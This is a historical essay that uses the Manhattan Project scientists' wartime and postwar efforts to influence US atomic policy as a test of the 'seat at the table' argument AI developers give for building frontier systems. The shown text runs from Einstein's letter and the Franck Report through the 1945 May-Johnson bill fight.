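# The Postwar Policy Influence of Manhattan Project Scientists as a Precedent for AI Developers

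## The argument from influence and the people who built the bomb

The Manhattan Project, a US Army programme that ran from 1942 to 1946, built the first atomic bombs. Thousands of scientists worked on it, and after the war many of them tried to shape what governments did with the weapon, with mixed results. They lobbied Congress, drafted a plan to put atomic materials under an international authority, sat on government committees, ran weapons laboratories, advised presidents and met Soviet colleagues. Because both officials and scientists left large archives, historians can often say who asked for what and who decided.

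People now use the same history in an argument about artificial intelligence (AI). Some of the people who build the most capable AI systems believe these systems could do enormous harm. One reason they and their supporters give for building them anyway is that builders gain a say in how the technology is governed. The scientists who built the bomb are the best-documented test of this seat-at-the-table argument.

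### The argument in steps

In its strongest form the argument runs as follows.

1. Building a frontier technology gives the builder knowledge that officials need and cannot easily get elsewhere.
2. Because officials need the knowledge, they give the builder access.
3. Access gives the builder influence over what officials decide.
4. The builder uses that influence to make the technology safer.
5. The benefit of the safer decisions exceeds the harm that the builder does by building.

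A defender can accept a low probability at step 3. Let p be the chance that the builder's presence turns an important decision towards safety, B the value of that change, and H the harm that the builder adds by building. The argument works only if pB is larger than H. If B is the avoidance of a catastrophe, a small p may be enough. H may also be small if rivals would have built much the same thing a few months later. But a builder with influence can also use it badly, for instance to weaken a rule that would restrict its own business, and the expected harm from that should be added to H. p should also exclude any influence that an outside expert would have had without building anything. All of these quantities are guesses, usually made by people with a stake in the answer.

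OpenAI made much of the argument in one sentence of its 2018 Charter, a statement of its principles. It wrote that it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to deal effectively with the social impact of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work), and that "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". OpenAI (2025) repeated the first half of that sentence in a letter to California's attorney general defending its move towards a for-profit structure. The company has since issued new principles, which give AGI less emphasis, according to Index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*. The Charter is therefore better evidence of how OpenAI justified its rise than of its policy in 2026.

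Anthropic makes the claim about knowledge most directly on its *Policy* page, where it describes itself as having "a front-row seat" to a technology that is improving faster than most people realise. The page does not offer influence as a reason for building AI, and it asks governments to set binding rules because the industry should not govern AI alone. In *Anthropic Against Itself*, the policy writer Leicht connects building to access, arguing that a company has to stay at the frontier to stay relevant to any conversation and that Anthropic's "ability to stay in the room" depends on it.

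Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has reasoned in the same way about influence inside a company. His biographer, Sebastian Mallaby, gives this account in an interview with Goldsmith in *The Many Challenges of AI Safety*. Hassabis sold DeepMind to Google in 2014 on terms that ruled out military use and promised an ethics committee separate from Google's management. Google went back on the deal, and from 2016 to 2019 Hassabis fought in secret for an independent oversight board, without success. He then told Mallaby that by leaning into Google he has a seat at the table and can speak up for safety when it matters. Mallaby calls this "a sort of flimsy scaffolding of reassurance for an alarmed world". The description is understandable, since Hassabis had first asked for a formal check on the company and was left hoping that colleagues would listen. Yet Mallaby also doubts that the world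 would be safer if Hassabis resigned and became a professor, since the race between companies would continue, which is also the defender's point about H.

Other critics doubt different steps. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes Oliver Habryka, who closed the Lightcone offices, a workspace for AI safety researchers, partly because of his worry about Anthropic. He feared that the company's plan amounted to being the good guys, doing a lot of capabilities research and trusting that "we will have a seat at the table when AI gets really dangerous". On step 4, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged that a leaked draft bill of Anthropic's was not clearly better than passing nothing, given how much state law it would have overridden. Leicht questions step 3. Anthropic tried and failed to broker a compromise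 on SB 1047, a California bill on AI safety. It then backed SB 53, a California bill to require more transparency from frontier developers. SB 53 became law, but Leicht suspects that its success was "somewhat politically overdetermined either way".

### Access, influence and selection

If Leicht is right about SB 53, Anthropic got what it asked for but did little to bring it about. Distinguishing a favorable outcome from influence over that outcome requires three definitions.

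Access means being heard by decision-makers, for example through a meeting, a seat on a committee or a memorandum that they read. Influence means moving a decision towards what the adviser wanted, when it would probably not have moved that way without the adviser. Selection means that officials choose advisers who already agree with them.

Influence is harder to document than access. In 2023, according to Mallaby, Hassabis suggested to Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, that he convene an international discussion of AI safety and invite China. Mallaby learned this from Sunak's advisers and others, since Hassabis never mentioned it. Britain held such a summit that November, and China attended. Hassabis certainly had access, but the summit doesn't prove that he had influence, because Sunak might have done the same without his suggestion.

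Selection is harder to spot because from outside it looks just like successful persuasion. An official who has already made up his mind looks for an expert who agrees, the expert recommends the policy, and the official adopts it. The useful evidence is when the official formed his view and how he treated experts who disagreed. If officials drop the dissenters and keep the supporters, the fact that they followed the supporters' advice is weak evidence of the supporters' power to persuade.

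The test for each episode is therefore to ask what the scientists wanted, what the government decided, and what it would probably have decided without them. The last answer is always a judgement, though some evidence bears on it: what decision-makers wrote before they heard from the scientists, who else was pressing for the same thing, and whether the scientists' involvement changed the date or terms of the decision.

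The test does not measure whether the influence did any good. Scientists who made matters worse by changing a decision would pass it but still count against the argument. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, concludes that the atomic scientists had significant foresight and achieved some notable successes, "but not obviously creating good effects overall". That conclusion covers step 5 as well as step 3.

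### Why AI researchers reach for this history

*The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) documents how widespread the comparison between AI and the bomb is in AI policy. In 2024 a commission that reports to the US Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to race for advanced AI. In February 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". People who want international rules for AI look to nuclear treaties and inspectors, and journalists compare the heads of AI companies with J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who directed the bomb's design. Gibbons thinks the analogy has misdirected policy, although she finds it useful as a warning against leaving enormous decisions to single individuals.

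Much of the interest in the bomb among AI researchers and the people who write for them centres on one book, Richard Rhodes's *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* (1986). The evidence for its readership is anecdotal. *Reflections on “Making the Atomic Bomb”* appeared on a blog on theoretical computer science and on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write. Rhodes spoke for more than two and a half hours in the Dwarkesh Podcast interview *Richard Rhodes — The making of the atomic bomb*, which covered the similarities between AI progress and the Manhattan Project. In *Why would anyone build it?*, Tallarita (2026) examined the book to learn why people keep building something they think could destroy civilisation, and called the bomb perhaps the only precedent that helps explain this.

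The reasons Tallarita found for building the bomb are familiar from AI: the discovery was inevitable, and if we do not build it the enemy will. He quotes the 1940 memorandum by Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two physicists in Birmingham, who thought the bomb might be unsuitable for Britain to use because it would kill so many civilians. They recommended building it anyway, as a counter-threat to a German one. Ord likewise finds that many of the scientists joined to get the bomb before Germany did. Later influence on policy was at most a by-product. Few of them had chosen the work to gain political standing, which limits the precedent a little but also makes the case cleaner in one way.

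Mallaby draws a moral from the same history, describing an "Oppenheimer syndrome" in which the scientist builds the bomb, expects to talk Truman out of using it or into handing it to the United Nations, and Truman throws him out of the office. This account simplifies what happened. In June 1945, Oppenheimer sat on the panel that reluctantly found no workable substitute for military use of the bomb. His disastrous meeting with Truman came that October, after the war had ended, and he advised the government for years afterward.

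### Who owned and ran the Manhattan Project

The American work began under civilian scientists. Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt in 1939 to warn of a possible German bomb, and Roosevelt then appointed an Advisory Committee on Uranium. Blank recounts in *Before there was Oppenheimer there was Vannevar Bush* that the committee spent $6,000. Its pace frustrated the physicists. In 1940 the uranium work passed to the new National Defense Research Committee under Vannevar Bush, an engineer who became the government's chief organiser of wartime science. James Conant, a chemist and the president of Harvard, was Bush's closest deputy.

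The Army took over the project in 1942, and General Leslie Groves of the Corps of Engineers, who had just overseen the construction of the Pentagon, assumed command that September. Ord puts American spending at about $15 million in the three years before the government fully committed itself and $1.8 billion in the three years after. At its peak the programme took 0.4% of US economic output and 0.2% of the workforce. Separating uranium isotopes required enormous factories and accounted for about 60% of the budget. The historian of science Anker (2025), in *General Groves invented the Atomic Bomb, not Oppenheimer*, gives Groves the credit. Even if we don't accept that claim, it points to a problem for the analogy with AI developers. If the builder is whoever controls the money, the plants and the schedule, then Groves built the bomb, and the physicists were his indispensable experts.

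The scientists worked mainly at four places. The Metallurgical Laboratory, or Met Lab, at the University of Chicago developed the reactors that make plutonium, under Arthur Compton. Ernest Lawrence's laboratory at Berkeley developed an electromagnetic method of separating uranium, and the Army built the full-scale separation plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. From 1943, the laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, designed the bombs under Oppenheimer.

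No scientist owned anything the Manhattan Project produced. The government owned the bombs, the uranium and the plutonium, and universities and companies ran the laboratories and factories under contract to it. An AI company, by contrast, owns its models. Leo Szilard, the Hungarian physicist who conceived the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, once held something like a property right in the idea. He applied for a patent in 1934 and gave it to the British Admiralty in 1936 to keep it secret. Ord finds that the patent had very few strategic consequences.

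The scientists had some influence at the start because they could withhold their labour. Groves planned to put the Los Alamos staff in uniform. Isidor Rabi and Robert Bacher, two physicists whom Oppenheimer badly wanted, objected, and early in 1943 Groves and Conant agreed that the laboratory would open under civilian status. The Army never converted it to a military laboratory. This counts as influence by the test above, because the scientists resisted an existing plan and the plan was dropped. It concerned their own working conditions, and it came before they had built anything.

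Secrecy limited the scientists' influence over the bomb's use. Groves compartmentalised the project so that each worker would learn only what the job required. Oppenheimer obtained a looser rule inside Los Alamos, where scientific staff could discuss the whole problem at a regular colloquium. But scientists at one site had few lawful ways to find out what those at another thought about the bomb's use, and they could not appeal to the public.

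The rule that kept scientists out of policy predated the Army's control of the project. Ord recounts that in 1941 Bush told Roosevelt that British scientists also advised on how to use the weapon. Roosevelt chose to keep such questions to a small high-level committee that included Bush and Conant, and Bush told the atomic scientists that they were not to consider, discuss or suggest policy. His diaries show that one aim was to silence Lawrence and Compton. Ord considers the exclusion a large mistake, because much of the best thinking about atomic policy came from the scientists, while the politicians spent so little time on it. The episode is awkward for step 2 of the seat-at-the-table argument, because officials needed the physicists' knowledge more than they had ever needed any scientist's, yet they arranged to get it without hearing the physicists' opinions.

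### Four groups of scientists

The phrase "the scientists" covers people in very different positions. Bush and Conant were senior advisers from the beginning, with direct access to the White House and the War Department. Oppenheimer, Compton, Lawrence and Enrico Fermi joined them in 1945 as the Scientific Panel of the Interim Committee, the body that advised Truman on the bomb.

The rank and file had no such line, even eminent scientists like Szilard and James Franck, a Nobel laureate at the Met Lab. Organised dissent arose mostly in Chicago because, according to CERN Courier, the laboratory had largely solved its main problems, the pace had slackened, and people had time to talk about the world after the war. Portside, drawing on Alice Kimball Smith's history of the scientists' movement, *A Peril and a Hope* (1965), reports that they came to want Japan to see the bomb's power and have a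 chance to surrender before suffering an atomic attack. They also wanted science to be free of official secrecy.

A third group made their careers in the weapons laboratories after the war, and the government continued to need what they built. The best known is Edward Teller, who pressed for the hydrogen bomb. Lawrence belonged to both this group and the advisers.

Other scientists left. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist with the British team, quit Los Alamos at the end of 1944, after learning that Germany was not close to a bomb. Many more returned to their universities after Japan surrendered. They could now speak in public and organise, though they still could not legally reveal classified information.

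## Advice and warnings during the war, 1939 to 1945

### The letter and the British report

The scientists began by asking for a weapons programme. Szilard helped Einstein write the letter of August 1939 that warned Roosevelt about a German bomb. Alexander Sachs, a Wall Street economist and friend of the president, agreed to deliver it. According to the Department of Energy's *Einstein's Letter*, Roosevelt did not see Sachs until 11 October and worried about the cost, but was persuaded over breakfast the next morning. Szilard and Teller attended the Uranium Committee's first meeting on 21 October. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* records that the committee requested only four tons of graphite and 50 tons of uranium oxide, for measurements.

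The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History calls the letter "vital". The historian Alex Wellerstein disagrees. He argued in Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* that some other part of the government, perhaps the Naval Research Laboratory, would soon have set up a similar committee. The Uranium Committee funded experiments and was not trying to build a bomb. By 1941 the Americans had concluded that reactors were probably feasible but that a bomb was probably too difficult to be worth pursuing during the war.

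Britain set up the MAUD Committee in 1940, building on the calculations of Frisch and Peierls. In July 1941 the committee estimated that about ten kilograms of uranium-235 would make an enormous explosion, that existing aircraft could carry the bomb, and that it could be ready in about two years. Lyman Briggs, who chaired the American committee, put the British reports in his safe without showing them to his members. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist, flew to Washington to find out why nobody had replied, and then went to Lawrence, who helped get the message to Bush, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. Bush may have needed less persuading than this story implies, since the Department of Energy's *The MAUD Report* states that he received a draft from his London office in July. He took the findings to Roosevelt on 9 October. Roosevelt told him to move as fast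 as possible but to come back before starting production, according to the Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb*.

The MAUD report is a better example of influence than Einstein's letter. It gave the Americans a bomb design, an estimate of the uranium needed and a date by which a bomb could be ready, and American policy changed soon after the right official read it. Einstein's letter may have brought some early research forward by a few months. Wellerstein admits that this is speculative, but the committee's small budget and Briggs's decision to lock the MAUD report in his safe both support him.

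For most of the time that the Manhattan Project's scientists thought they were racing Germany, Germany had no comparable project. In 1942, as the American programme moved towards production, Germany's leaders decided against an all-out effort to build a bomb, partly because they expected it to come too late for the war. The scientists' advocacy and labour may therefore have done little to protect anyone from a German bomb, while bringing nuclear weapons into the world years earlier than a peacetime government would have paid for them. Einstein came to a similar view, saying that he "would have never lifted a finger" had he known that Germany would fail (quoted in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Virtual Tour*).

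In the scientists' defence, German chemists had discovered fission, Germany had begun uranium research, and nobody in Chicago could have known about the decision of 1942. This defence weakens late in the war, when Rotblat learned the truth and left while almost everyone else stayed. The officials in charge did not regard the German threat as a condition of the work. *Physicists and the 1945 Decision to Drop the Bomb* (Byers, 2002) quotes Groves's record of a talk with the Under Secretary of War in March 1945. The two men agreed that Germany's defeat would end the race but "would not remove the necessity for going ahead".

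### Bohr, Churchill and Roosevelt

The physicist Niels Bohr escaped from occupied Denmark in 1943 and joined the project with the British team. He expected the alliance with the Soviet Union to break down after the war and an arms race to follow. Oppenheimer described Bohr's proposal for preventing this in lectures he gave in 1963 and 1964, which The New York Review of Books printed in shortened form. Bohr wanted Roosevelt, or someone with his authority, to talk to Stalin before the bomb existed, offer cooperation in science and industry, and ask in return for an open world in which no country could prepare such weapons secretly. There would be no public announcement until the leaders reached an understanding.

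Bohr had direct access to both Roosevelt and Churchill. Felix Frankfurter, a Supreme Court justice, described Bohr's ideas to Roosevelt early in 1944 and came away with an encouraging word for Bohr to take to London. Bohr met Churchill that May but could hardly speak, because Churchill spent much of the meeting bickering with his own scientific adviser, Lord Cherwell. Bohr's follow-up letter of 22 May, *Bohr Letter to Churchill* (Bohr, 1944), warned of the coming change in relations between states. Oppenheimer knew of no reply. In late August, after Frankfurter had given Roosevelt Bohr's memorandum, Bohr had a long talk with the president and left enormously encouraged.

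About three weeks later, Roosevelt and Churchill met at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's home in New York State, and initialled an aide-memoire, *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (Roosevelt and Churchill, 1944). In it they rejected the suggestion that the world be told about "tube alloys", the British code name for the bomb project, with a view to an international agreement. They wrote that the bomb "might perhaps, after mature consideration, be used against the Japanese". They also ordered enquiries into Bohr's activities to make sure he leaked nothing, "particularly to the Russians".

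Oppenheimer thought that Roosevelt and Churchill had totally misunderstood Bohr, who had never proposed simply telling the world. There is good evidence of confusion. *Bush's Memo of Conference* (Bush, 1944) describes a White House meeting on 22 September at which Roosevelt asked whether Bohr could be trusted and how Frankfurter knew about the project. Bush and Cherwell vouched for Bohr. But Bush, apparently relying on Cherwell, wrote that Bohr wanted immediate disclosure, the use of the bomb as a threat against Germany, and a peace maintained by Britain and America. This is close to the opposite of Bohr's plan. A clearer explanation probably would not have saved the plan, however, because Bohr actually proposed approaching Stalin, and the two leaders were worried enough about leaks to the Russians to order a watch on him.

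One copy of the aide-memoire stayed with Roosevelt and another went to Cherwell. After Roosevelt died, American officials had no authenticated text, and Stimson, the Secretary of War, had to ask the British for a photograph of it. A note to Churchill, in *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*, gives these details. Roosevelt had thus settled a large question of atomic policy without leaving his own advisers a reliable record.

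Bush and Conant had more success than Bohr with a similar warning. On 30 September 1944 they sent Stimson a memorandum about the limits of secrecy, the danger of an arms race and the need for international inspection. Burr (2005), in *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II*, reports two historians' view that Roosevelt's casual belief in a lasting Anglo-American monopoly had alarmed Bush and Conant. Bush also passed Bohr's memoranda to Stimson after Roosevelt's death, though Bohr never got to see Stimson. Bohr's more lasting effect was on Oppenheimer. Wellerstein (2012), in *What Bohr told Beria*, finds Bohr's thinking plainly visible in the plan for international control that Oppenheimer later helped to write.

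### Szilard's meeting with Byrnes

Szilard tried to reach Roosevelt too. In March 1945 he wrote a memorandum about the postwar world, predicting that an enemy could smuggle a few bombs into American cities by sea and truck and detonate them later. Einstein wrote to Roosevelt asking him to see Szilard. According to Byers, the letter was unopened on Roosevelt's desk when he died on 12 April.

Szilard next approached Truman through an acquaintance with connections in Kansas City, and Truman's staff sent him to James Byrnes, a former senator whom Truman was about to make Secretary of State. Szilard visited him in late May with Harold Urey, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist, and Walter Bartky, a colleague from Chicago. Szilard recalled that Byrnes worried about the Soviet hold on Poland, Romania and Hungary and thought that possession of the bomb would make the Russians "more manageable". Byrnes refused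 to pass the memorandum to Truman, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016).

Most of this account comes from Szilard, who disliked Byrnes from then on. If it is roughly right, Szilard had put his case in person to one of the most important men he could have reached. Byrnes was Truman's representative on the Interim Committee, and within days of their meeting he proposed the committee's recommendation to use the bomb.

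### What the Interim Committee had already decided

Stimson set up the Interim Committee in early May with Truman's approval. Its members included Stimson, Byrnes, three other officials and three scientists: Bush, Conant and Karl Compton, a physicist who was president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Arthur Compton's brother. Four more scientists sat on the committee's Scientific Panel.

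The panel attended the meeting of 31 May. Lawrence suggested that a demonstration might persuade Japan to surrender, and the members discussed it over lunch. The Department of Energy's *Debate Over How to Use the Bomb* lists their objections: the bomb might fail, the Japanese might shoot down the plane or move American prisoners into the area, and a demonstration could waste the shock of a new weapon. On 1 June the committee recommended using the bomb against Japan as soon as possible and without warning, on a war plant surrounded by workers' homes. Stimson reported this to Truman on 6 June. Byers notes that some historians think Byrnes had already told Truman on 1 June and that Truman made up his mind then.

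The members also recognized the danger of an arms race. They accepted that the American monopoly could not last long, and industrialists from the project told them that the Soviet Union was three to ten years behind in production facilities. Stimson told Truman that most members favoured eventual international agreements with inspection. They still wanted to use the bomb, and to keep producing as much fissionable material as possible if no agreement was reached.

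### The Franck Report

Arthur Compton briefed the Met Lab's staff on 2 June. The Department of Energy describes a briefing on the Interim Committee's conclusions, but Byers thinks Compton did not disclose the recommendation of immediate use. The briefing prompted the laboratory to form a committee of seven under Franck, which included Szilard and the chemist Glenn Seaborg. The biophysicist Eugene Rabinowitch did most of the drafting. The committee finished on 11 June, ten days after the recommendation and five days after Truman had heard it.

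*The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) argued that secrecy would protect the United States for only a few years. Scientists elsewhere knew the basic physics, Soviet physicists were capable of retracing the American work, and a country as large as the Soviet Union would surely find uranium. Superior industry would not help much either. America could build more and better bombs, but an enemy who feared them would be tempted to strike first, because atomic weapons gave an attacker an unusual advantage. Franck's committee calculated that within ten years, ten tons of atomic explosives could devastate 500 square miles. Without an international agreement, it saw only one defence, which was to scatter America's cities and industries across the country.

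An agreement depended on trust, and the committee argued that a country that had secretly built the bomb and dropped it without warning would struggle to convince others that it wanted the weapon abolished. The committee therefore proposed demonstrating the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island. It did not rule out using the bomb on Japan if Japan then refused an ultimatum and the United Nations and the American public approved.

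The report also makes a less discussed argument, which assumes that international control was unlikely. In that case, an arms race would start as soon as anyone saw the bomb work, and the United States would gain by delaying that moment while it built up its lead. The committee therefore doubted that even a demonstration was wise, unless Congress would not keep funding the work without seeing a result, in which case waiting might be worse. The case against surprise use was thus meant to persuade hard-headed nationalists as well as people hoping for world government.

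The report's forecast was fairly accurate. It estimated that other nations would need three or four years to overcome the American head start and eight or ten to draw level. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, four years and three weeks after Hiroshima. It had help from spies inside the Manhattan Project, which the report had not anticipated, so the forecast was partly right for the wrong reason. Vaynman (2005), in *Nuclear Time Capsule*, also credits the report with identifying control of uranium and other nuclear materials as the key to controlling the weapon.

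The Franck Report was weaker as advice to officials in the middle of a war. It said little about how the war would end if a demonstration failed, and it expressed doubt that the first bombs would break Japan's will to resist. Historians still dispute whether they did. The report dealt more with the following decade than with the next ten weeks, which Stimson had to plan for.

Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June. An aide told him, falsely, that Stimson was out of town, so Franck left it with one of Stimson's assistants, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017). Compton attached a covering note complaining that the report ignored the lives the bomb would save. In fact, the report discussed the saving of American lives and argued that other harms might outweigh it. Nobody knows whether Stimson read the report. The Army later inked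 out some sentences in every copy, and Rabinowitch remembered feeling that a "soundproof wall" surrounded the Chicago scientists.

Vaynman concludes that neither the Interim Committee nor its panel seriously considered the Franck Report's proposals on international control. That seems a fair description of what happened to the document. But Bush and Conant had made its central argument about an arms race to Stimson eight months earlier, and the committee had discussed inspection before Franck's group met. The report's new argument was that how America first used the bomb would affect whether anyone later trusted the country. The committee had already taken the opposite course on that point.

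### The Chicago poll and Szilard's petition

On 12 July 1945 Farrington Daniels, the director of the Met Lab, polled 150 of its scientists on what to do with the bomb. He and Compton published the results in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in 1948.

| Option | Votes |
|---|---|
| Use the bombs in whatever way is militarily most effective | 23 |
| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 69 |
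| Give an experimental demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives present, then a chance to surrender before full use | 39 |
| Demonstrate the bomb publicly but withhold it from military use | 16 |
| Keep the bomb as secret as possible and do not use it in this war | 3 |

The result could support almost any side. Of the 150, 127 rejected going straight to full military use, but 131 chose an option that allowed full use eventually, and only 19 would have withheld the bomb from military use altogether. The most popular answer, a "military demonstration in Japan", was also the vaguest. It might mean an explosion over an isolated base, but an official could read it as permission to bomb one city and wait.

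Szilard was meanwhile circulating a petition, which at first opposed any use of the bomb but which he softened to attract more signers. In the final version, he and his colleagues told Truman that atomic attacks on Japan could not be justified, at least until the United States had published its peace terms in detail and given Japan a chance to surrender. The 70 signatures usually quoted are those of Szilard and 69 others at the Met Lab. Another 67 people signed at Oak Ridge before the military stopped the petition there, saying it revealed that a usable bomb existed.

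Szilard's petition made no progress at Los Alamos. Teller had meant to circulate it, but he later said that Oppenheimer dissuaded him by arguing that scientists had no business applying political pressure and knew too little about politics. Oppenheimer had by then advised the government on the use of the bomb as a member of the Scientific Panel. His access to the government did not give the other scientists at Los Alamos a voice, and in this case he used his standing to discourage them from speaking for themselves.

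Groves insisted that the petition go through official channels. Szilard gave it to Compton, who passed it with the poll results to Colonel Kenneth Nichols, the Army engineer who ran the project day to day. Nichols sent it to Groves, who held it until August before forwarding it to Stimson's office. Stimson's assistant filed it as secret. Neither Stimson nor Truman saw it before the bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August. Groves then looked for evidence of wrongdoing that he could use to punish Szilard, but found none.

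Truman had heard the committee's recommendation six weeks before Szilard finished the petition, so Groves's delay does not fully explain its failure. Szilard may not have expected to win. Byers quotes his hope that many scientists would go "clearly and unmistakably on record" against the use of the bomb on moral grounds, and they did. The Chicago scientists had more success after the war, when they could take their case to Congress and the public.

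### The scientists who had a seat

The four members of the Scientific Panel faced none of these obstacles. They had met the Interim Committee in person, and its members asked for their opinion on the first use of the bomb. They gave it on 16 June in a report of about a page.

Compton, Lawrence and colleagues (1945), in *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons*, told the committee that their fellow scientists were divided, with some wanting a purely technical demonstration and others stressing the American lives that military use could save. The panel leaned towards the second group and wrote, "we see no acceptable alternative to direct military use." It also recommended telling Britain, the Soviet Union, France and China about the weapon before it was used, and inviting their suggestions on how to cooperate. The four ended by saying that scientists had no special competence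 to solve the political, social and military problems of atomic power, although they had just given advice on one of those problems.

On 21 June the Interim Committee reaffirmed its recommendation. It was probably not following its scientists, because it had adopted the recommendation 15 days before the panel agreed with it, and Stimson had already taken it to Truman. As early as May 1943, a policy committee of the Manhattan Project had discussed dropping the first bomb on a Japanese fleet. In April 1945 Groves wrote that the target "is and was always expected to be Japan". Arthur Compton himself thought that using the bomb had seemed a foregone conclusion from the beginning, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Interim Committee* (2014).

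Groves went further and said the main purpose of the Interim Committee was to show the public that the War Department had not made the decision alone. But Groves is a poor witness to other people's motives, and Stimson seems to have taken the committee's work on postwar policy seriously. Historians also disagree about how much was left to decide. Burr contrasts Gar Alperovitz and Martin Sherwin, who think Truman made a real choice, with Barton Bernstein, who finds that Truman never questioned the assumption that the bomb would be used. The panel does not appear to have changed the outcome on either account.

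It is unclear whether the committee would have changed course if the panel had backed a demonstration. A united objection from Oppenheimer, Fermi, Lawrence and Compton would have been much harder to dismiss than Franck's report, but Lawrence had raised the idea on 31 May and the members had rejected it the same day. Officials had picked their advisers from the leaders of the project, who had spent years trying to get a bomb ready for this war. Their positions made them likely to agree with the officials, even if no one chose them for their opinions. Oppenheimer had also been working with the committee that selected targets.

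Through the target committee, scientists had more practical influence over how to use the bomb, advising on the height of the explosion and the size of a suitable city. But Stimson had the authority to overrule the committee, and he removed Kyoto from the list after it had made the city one of its highest-priority targets.

The strongest case for the panel's influence concerns the Soviet Union. On 6 June Truman and Stimson had agreed that the president would stall if the Soviets asked about atomic weapons at the coming Potsdam conference. On 21 June, after receiving the panel's advice, the Interim Committee recommended that Truman raise the subject himself. Stimson then suggested that Truman tell Stalin the bomb could become a force for peace with proper agreements, according to Atomic Archive's *The Franck Report and Its Critics*. The panel probably contributed to this change, but so did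 Bush and Conant, who had been pressing Stimson about the Soviet Union for months.

Little of the advice was followed at Potsdam. Byrnes opposed discussing the bomb with the Russians and Churchill opposed mentioning it at all, but they eventually agreed that a brief mention would spare them the worst accusations of double-dealing. On 24 July Truman walked over to Stalin without his interpreter, to keep the conversation casual, and told him that the United States had a powerful new weapon. Stalin, by Truman's account, wished him luck with it. Truman did not ask for suggestions or propose any cooperation, and Oppenheimer said the approach "was carrying casualness rather far."

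## Lobbying Congress for civilian control, 1945 to 1946

### The War Department's bill

On 19 July 1945, the Interim Committee discussed a law to govern atomic energy in the United States after the war. General Kenneth Royall of the War Department and William Marbury, a private attorney, had drafted a bill that gave Army and Navy officers four of the nine seats on a new commission.

According to the notes of the Interim Committee (1945), Bush and Conant wanted an all-civilian commission. Royall answered that the field was mainly military and that Congress would probably act faster if the commission reflected this. Conant disliked the commission's sweeping powers over research. Bush thought the censorship rules were too broad and wanted the law to permit any publication that did not endanger national security. Younger scientists made much the same objections in public three months later.

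Truman asked Congress to act on 3 October, and Representative Andrew May of Kentucky and Senator Edwin Johnson of Colorado introduced the bill the same day. *The Natural Business of a Scientist* (Drueding, 2004) describes its main provisions. A part-time commission would set policy, and a full-time administrator and deputy would run the organisation. The bill neither required nor barred military officers in either post. The commission would take custody of ores, plants, patents and technical information, and have full power over research involving fission or the transmutation of elements on any scale. Breaking a security regulation could bring ten years in prison and a $100,000 fine, rising to thirty years and $300,000 for passing on information with intent to endanger American interests.

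May allowed one day of hearings, on 9 October. Groves, Bush and Conant testified that only government control could prevent the misuse of atomic power, according to *The May-Johnson Bill*, a chapter of the Department of Energy's history of the project. Two days later Oppenheimer, Lawrence and Fermi signed a telegram, meant for the public, that praised the bill as "the fruits of well-informed and experienced consideration". Arthur Compton, the fourth member of the Scientific Panel, did not sign.

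Oppenheimer had misgivings about the bill. He told a congressional committee that "you could do almost anything under that bill", and that a wise commission could operate under it with almost complete freedom. But he wanted a law quickly, so that physicists could get back to work and the United States would have a basis for international negotiations. Bush and Conant had criticised the draft bill in July, but they defended the bill in October after winning some changes, including an instruction to encourage research in universities. They had raised their objections in private and supported the compromise in public, as members of such committees are often expected to do.

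### Why the younger scientists objected

For two months after Hiroshima, the scientists had mostly kept quiet, as the War Department had asked. Szilard brought copies of the bill to the Met Lab around 9 October. Herbert Anderson, a physicist visiting from Los Alamos, wrote home that his confidence in Oppenheimer, Lawrence, Compton and Fermi was shaken, and that he believed "these worthy men were duped". An unsubstantiated rumour spread that Groves had described the bill to the panel aloud and left out the possibility of military control.

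The secrecy penalties angered many scientists, but Drueding argues that the bill's omissions worried them more. The bill contained nothing about a future agreement on international control and little about peaceful uses. Howard Curtis, a physicist at Oak Ridge, thought a foreign scientist who read it would conclude that the Americans were "getting ready to bomb us in a big way". The scientists feared that such a law would start the arms race they hoped diplomacy would prevent.

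The scientists were somewhat unfair to the bill. Drueding, who sympathises with them, concludes that it was not an overt grab for military control, since the president could have appointed civilians to every post. But the scientists had worked under Groves and had little reason to trust officials with that kind of discretion.

Scientists' distrust of the bill depended on where they had spent the war. Those at Chicago and Oak Ridge, where the Army had strictly compartmentalised the work, opposed it at once. At Los Alamos, where Oppenheimer had secured freer discussion, many believed him when he said that he was improving the bill and that public opposition would do harm. Willy Higinbotham, who chaired the Los Alamos association, wrote to Chicago on 16 October that "there is no unanimity of opinion here yet", as Garisto recounts in the American Physical Society's newspaper. Oppenheimer had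 discouraged Szilard's petition there three months earlier, but this time he only delayed his colleagues' opposition.

### The campaign in Washington

Scientists had formed an association at each of the main laboratories soon after the bombings, so they could respond to the bill within days. The Chicago group recruited Edward Levi, a law professor, to analyse it, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. By 15 October several scientists were working out of a Washington hotel. Protests from scientists and the public persuaded May to hold a second day of hearings on 18 October, when Szilard and Anderson testified against the bill. Compton criticised its security provisions. Oppenheimer again supported the bill, but asked for an amendment to keep the new commission from holding up research.

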